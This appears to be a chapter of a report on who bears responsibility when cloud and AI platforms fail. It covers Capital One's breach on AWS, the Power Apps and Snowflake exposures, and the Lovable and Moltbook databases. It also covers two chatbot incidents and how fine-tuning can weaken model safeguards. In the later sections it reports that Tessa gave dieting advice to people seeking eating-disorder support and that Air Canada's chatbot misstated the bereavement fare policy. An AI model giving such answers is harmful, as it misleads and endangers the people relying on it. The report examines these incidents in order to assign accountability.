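Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought Amazon shared the blame. In a letter described in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, they asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law. They argued that Amazon knew or should have known about this type of attack and that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier. They cited a 2018 email in which a security expert urged Amazon to adopt protections that Google and Microsoft already used. An Amazon official replied that the company would consider the suggestion.

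In an August 2019 letter to Amazon, which Compliance Alliance quotes, Wyden argued that if several organisations make similar configuration errors, it is time to ask whether the technology should be safer and whether its maker shares responsibility.

Amazon called the senators' claim baseless. A spokesperson told The Hill that the hacker had first exploited Capital One's firewall and could then have used other methods to get the data. This may be true, but it doesn't answer Wyden's broader point, because a provider can be partly responsible for an attack even if it wasn't the only safeguard against it. The commission confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to say whether it would investigate.

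The courts never decided the question either. People whose data the hacker took filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and Amazon. Mealey's (2020) reported that in September 2020 a federal judge allowed negligence, contract and unjust enrichment claims to proceed at least in part against both companies. Amazon then asked for judgment without a trial, but the parties settled before the judge ruled. Capital One agreed to pay $190 million, according to American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million*, and both companies denied liability. The judge's final approval, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2022), mentions commitments by Capital One to improve its security but none by Amazon.

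In November 2019, Amazon released IMDSv2, the stricter version of the metadata service. The announcement, AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, first describes the danger of a misconfigured firewall that lets attackers reach the metadata service, though it doesn't mention Capital One. Amazon had therefore found a way to protect customers from their own mistake, but it still described the old version as "fully secure" and left it on by default. Amazon was facing lawsuits over the breach at the time, which may partly explain the wording. It didn't begin making IMDSv2 the default until 2023.

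### Microsoft Power Apps, 2021

Capital One misconfigured its own firewall, while Microsoft Power Apps customers exposed data by not changing one of Microsoft's default settings.

Power Apps lets organisations build websites, called portals, with little programming. A portal shows visitors lists of records from a database. Permissions on the database tables blocked public access by default, but they did not apply to a list unless the customer turned on a separate setting for that list. If a customer turned on a list's data feed but missed that setting, anyone could read the records, even if the customer had set careful permissions on the table.

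UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) reports that the security company found more than a thousand publicly readable lists on a few hundred portals. Some of the lists were meant to be public. UpGuard notified 47 organisations whose portals exposed personal information, 38 million records in total. The organisations included American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Denton County in Texas, where one list held 632,171 records of vaccination appointments.

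UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2021. Microsoft closed the case five days later, having decided that the behaviour was "by design". This was correct in the narrow sense that the software worked as documented, and the documentation warned customers about the setting. But several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their portals without finding the problem. Microsoft's own staff had also overlooked the warning, and one of their portals exposed 332,000 records from the company's payroll support service, so a warning was probably not enough.

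Indiana accepted the blame for its portal and signed a certificate confirming that it had misconfigured the system. Its chief information officer also accused UpGuard of looking for flaws to win business, which UpGuard denies. The state had trouble investigating because Microsoft held the access logs. A month after closing the portal to the public, Indiana's staff still didn't know when UpGuard had downloaded the data. Microsoft's logs eventually showed that nobody else had downloaded it. A customer with a fine-tuned model can likewise be responsible for investigating a failure when the platform holds most of the evidence.

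Within two months of UpGuard's report, Microsoft had released a tool for finding exposed lists and arranged for new portals to have the permissions on by default. Customers could still make a list public, but only by choosing to. A Microsoft representative told Jercich (*Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*) that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way. That could well be right, but UpGuard counted only the exposed portals it found, so its figures can't show what share of customers were affected.

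The new default didn't prevent every later leak. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Power Pages Data Exposure Reviewed*, a researcher describes finding, through authorised testing alone, several million sensitive records exposed on websites built with Power Pages, a related Microsoft product.

### Snowflake, 2024

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. From April 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, says the thefts affected at least 165 organisations, including AT&T and Ticketmaster, and exposed the data of more than 100 million people.

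Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own corporate systems. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant traced every incident it handled to a customer's stolen credentials. The thieves had collected the passwords, in some cases years earlier, with malware on computers that didn't belong to Snowflake. The affected accounts didn't require multi-factor login, so a password was enough. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Unauthorized user access to Snowflake customer accounts* relayed Snowflake's position that the attacks didn't result from a vulnerability in its products.

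Under the cloud industry's usual division of duties, this was the customers' failure, since they hadn't replaced old passwords or required multi-factor authentication. But Snowflake had some control over both. According to TechTarget, at least 79.7 per cent of the accounts the thieves used had previously exposed credentials. A provider can check its customers' passwords against known stolen ones, and Snowflake later introduced a feature called Leaked Password Protection.

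Snowflake also began strengthening its login rules by letting administrators make multi-factor login compulsory for their users, according to TechRadar's *Snowflake is bringing in some big MFA changes following recent security incidents*. Users who hadn't set it up got a prompt to do so, and another three days later if they declined.

In October 2024, Snowflake made multi-factor login the default for new accounts. It then announced a plan to end password-only logins everywhere by November 2025. The first stage would exempt customers that had written their own login policies, but later stages would override those policies. Snowflake declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many of its customers already used multi-factor login, so outsiders couldn't judge how much the plan would change.

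Snowflake delayed its deadline for ending password-only sign-ins by almost a year. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives a revised schedule that ends between August and October 2026, and says that customers had found the earlier milestones too complex. The change is harder for software than for people. Many customers have programs that log in with a password, and someone has to rewrite them before the old method stops working. Trial accounts are exempt, as are reader accounts, which customers use to share data with outsiders.

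Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes the change as part of a "shared destiny model" with its customers. More importantly, customers can no longer opt out of the protection under the new rule. Snowflake also gave administrators a tool that lists the users and programs likely to lose access, and a way to request more time.

### How long the safer setting took

The three companies moved at very different speeds.

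| | First warning or attack | Safer setting available | Default for new resources | Compulsory for existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's metadata service | Expert's email, 2018 | November 2019 | In stages from March 2023 | No |
| Microsoft Power Apps | UpGuard's report, June 2021 | Already available | Announced by August 2021 | No |
| Snowflake's logins | Attacks from April 2024 | For administrators, 2024 | October 2024 | Planned for August to October 2026 |

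Much of the difference probably comes from what each change could break. A new Power Apps portal has no visitors yet, so Microsoft could change the default with little disruption. Amazon kept the old metadata service for customers whose tools relied on it, and Snowflake had to wait for customers to rewrite their software.

All three companies acted after outsiders had found the weakness. A provider that quietly fixes a bad default in time leaves no case to report, so these cases don't show that providers act only under pressure.

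### Applications built by AI: Lovable and Moltbook

Customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Snowflake could have found the relevant setting in a manual, but customers of AI application builders may not know that the setting exists.

Lovable, a Stockholm company, sells a service that turns a plain-language description into a working web application. Many of these applications keep their users' data in an online database. These databases need row-level security, rules that determine which records each visitor may read or change. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Palmer reports discovering in March 2025 that applications built with Lovable often lacked adequate rules, so strangers could read sensitive data and add false records. PT Security's *PT-2025-23236* (2025) reports more than 170 exposed applications.

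Lovable disputes that this was a flaw in its product, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting its application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, notes this objection and rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* instead blames the platform for insecure defaults and for failing to check that the rules worked.

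Pluto has the better argument about the missing rules. Customers use Lovable because they can't or don't want to write the code themselves, yet Palmer observes that the design of these applications leaves the security burden with them. A customer who accepts a duty in a contract may still be unable to carry it out. Lovable wrote the code and could have checked every new application for missing rules with far less effort than thousands of customers would need to learn about database security.

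Lovable's argument is stronger when a rule exists but is wrong. A shop's owner knows that its prices should be public and its customers' addresses should not. PT Security also mentions a leak of 18,697 student records caused by an inverted login check, which apparently let in the wrong people. A scanner that only confirmed the presence of a login check would have passed that application. A platform's general safety test likewise can't catch failures specific to a customer's field.

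Lovable had another exposure in April 2026. According to OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an AI-written summary in an international incident monitor, a flaw in the platform let unauthorised people see chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. Lovable denied that this was a data breach. The summary attributes the exposure to broken access controls and unclear documentation, both of which Lovable was responsible for fixing.

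Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had nearly the same problem as the first Lovable applications. According to SecurityBrief UK, its founder, Matt Schlicht, had written on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database company that gives each application a key that visitors' browsers can see. This is safe if the application also has row-level security rules. The security company Wiz found in *Hacking Moltbook* that Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key opened the whole database.

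According to AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the exposed data included 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys, which are codes that software uses in place of a password. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's report.

At least three parties could have prevented the leak. Supabase could have refused to serve a table without rules, the AI coding tool could have written the rules, and Schlicht could have had someone review the site before opening it. AVID's entry lists Moltbook as the developer and leaves the deployer field blank. This fits the legal position reasonably well, since Schlicht ran the site, but the entry omits the maker of the tool that wrote the faulty code. If the tool makes the same mistake for other customers, their entries won't be linked to this one.

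Customers who fine-tune a model are in some ways worse off than Schlicht, who could have hired a programmer to read the code and find the missing rules. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a customer has to test the model or rely on someone else's test.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot suggested that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel. The law firm Lerners notes that the chatbot's answer linked to a page that explained this, but Moffatt didn't read the page.

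Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares, before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada replied that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure. It also suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information by failing to take reasonable care.

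In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The airline was the only respondent, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a software supplier should share the cost. An injured person will usually sue the company they dealt with, because they have no contract with the vendor and may not know who it is. That company can then try to recover the money under its own contract with the vendor, and if it does so privately, no court has to explain how the two should divide the loss.

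The case also involved a much simpler failure than lost refusals. The conversation took place in the month that ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably an older design. Anyone, including a small-claims tribunal, could show that its answer was wrong by comparing it with the airline's policy, without understanding how the chatbot worked. It would be harder for a claimant to show that fine-tuning had weakened a model.

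### The eating disorder chatbot Tessa

Of these cases, Tessa most resembles the dispute a failed fine-tuned model might cause, because the vendor and its customer disagreed about who had approved a change in the chatbot's behaviour.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered the chatbot Tessa to people seeking help. The company Cass had developed it with university researchers. The version the researchers tested could give only prewritten answers. One researcher told NPR (2023) that the team had chosen this design because AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders.

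In 2022, Cass added a generative AI feature that let the chatbot Tessa compose its own answers. According to Futurism, Cass made this change across all its products. In May 2023, users reported that Tessa had given them dieting and weight loss advice, which can harm people with eating disorders. Morris (2023) reports in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that the chatbot would replace its human helpline staff.

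Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both could be right, since a contract can allow a vendor to upgrade its product without requiring it to announce each upgrade. Rauws also said that Tessa had worked really well in most cases and had advised users to consult their healthcare providers. But good performance in most cases does not rule out a few answers that could seriously harm a vulnerable person.

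If Thompson's account is correct, the researchers' tests had become irrelevant and nobody at NEDA realised it. Cass knew about the software change, and NEDA knew how vulnerable its users were. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's rule that each activity should have one accountable party, the contract would have named someone to approve the change and repeat the tests.

Fine-tuning customers are somewhat better protected against a silent replacement, because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Changes around the model, such as a new guardrail version, can still affect them. When the provider retires a base model, they also face NEDA's question of whether anyone will repeat the old tests on the new version.

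### The record on harm from fine-tuned models

No one traced the harm in any of these seven cases to a model that a customer had fine-tuned. Five involved exposed data, and the reports on Air Canada and Tessa contain no claim that fine-tuning caused the chatbots' answers. The cases therefore don't confirm that the losses of safeguards measured in experiments have hurt real end users, though such harm could have gone unnoticed because it would be hard to recognise.

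An exposed database looks the same to everyone who finds it, but a harmful answer from a chatbot may appear once, to one end user. A journalist who obtains the answer can report that a company's chatbot behaved badly, but can't tell whether the base model, the customer's training examples or the standing instructions caused it. The customer or the platform could compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, but neither has much reason to publish an unfavourable result.

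The evidence may also be gone by the time a complaint reaches a lawyer. When a provider shuts down a base model, its fine-tuned versions stop working too, so nobody can run the comparison again. Platforms delete most logs after about 30 days, and some customers have arranged for no logs to be kept.

Some harm may be too slight or too scattered to be reported. If a bank's assistant becomes a little more willing to help with a fraud, the victims will notice the fraudster but not the assistant's role. Pre-deployment tests at OpenAI and Microsoft may also be stopping the worst models, in which case the absence of reports would partly reflect prevented harm. But those tests don't cover models that customers train on their own machines.

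Incident databases have these problems too because they rely on other people's reports. The AI Incident Database, which collects news coverage of harm from AI, includes VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) under incident 545. The incident's title describes Tessa's diet advice as "unauthorized". This matches NEDA's position, but Cass said the contract covered the change.

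An incident database could make harm from fine-tuning easier to find by also recording which base model the product used, whether anyone had fine-tuned it, on whose platform, and how the model scored on its last safety test. AVID's entry for Moltbook names one developer and no deployer. A fine-tuned model can involve a model provider, a platform and a customer, and an investigator would need all three names to find other customers with the same problem.
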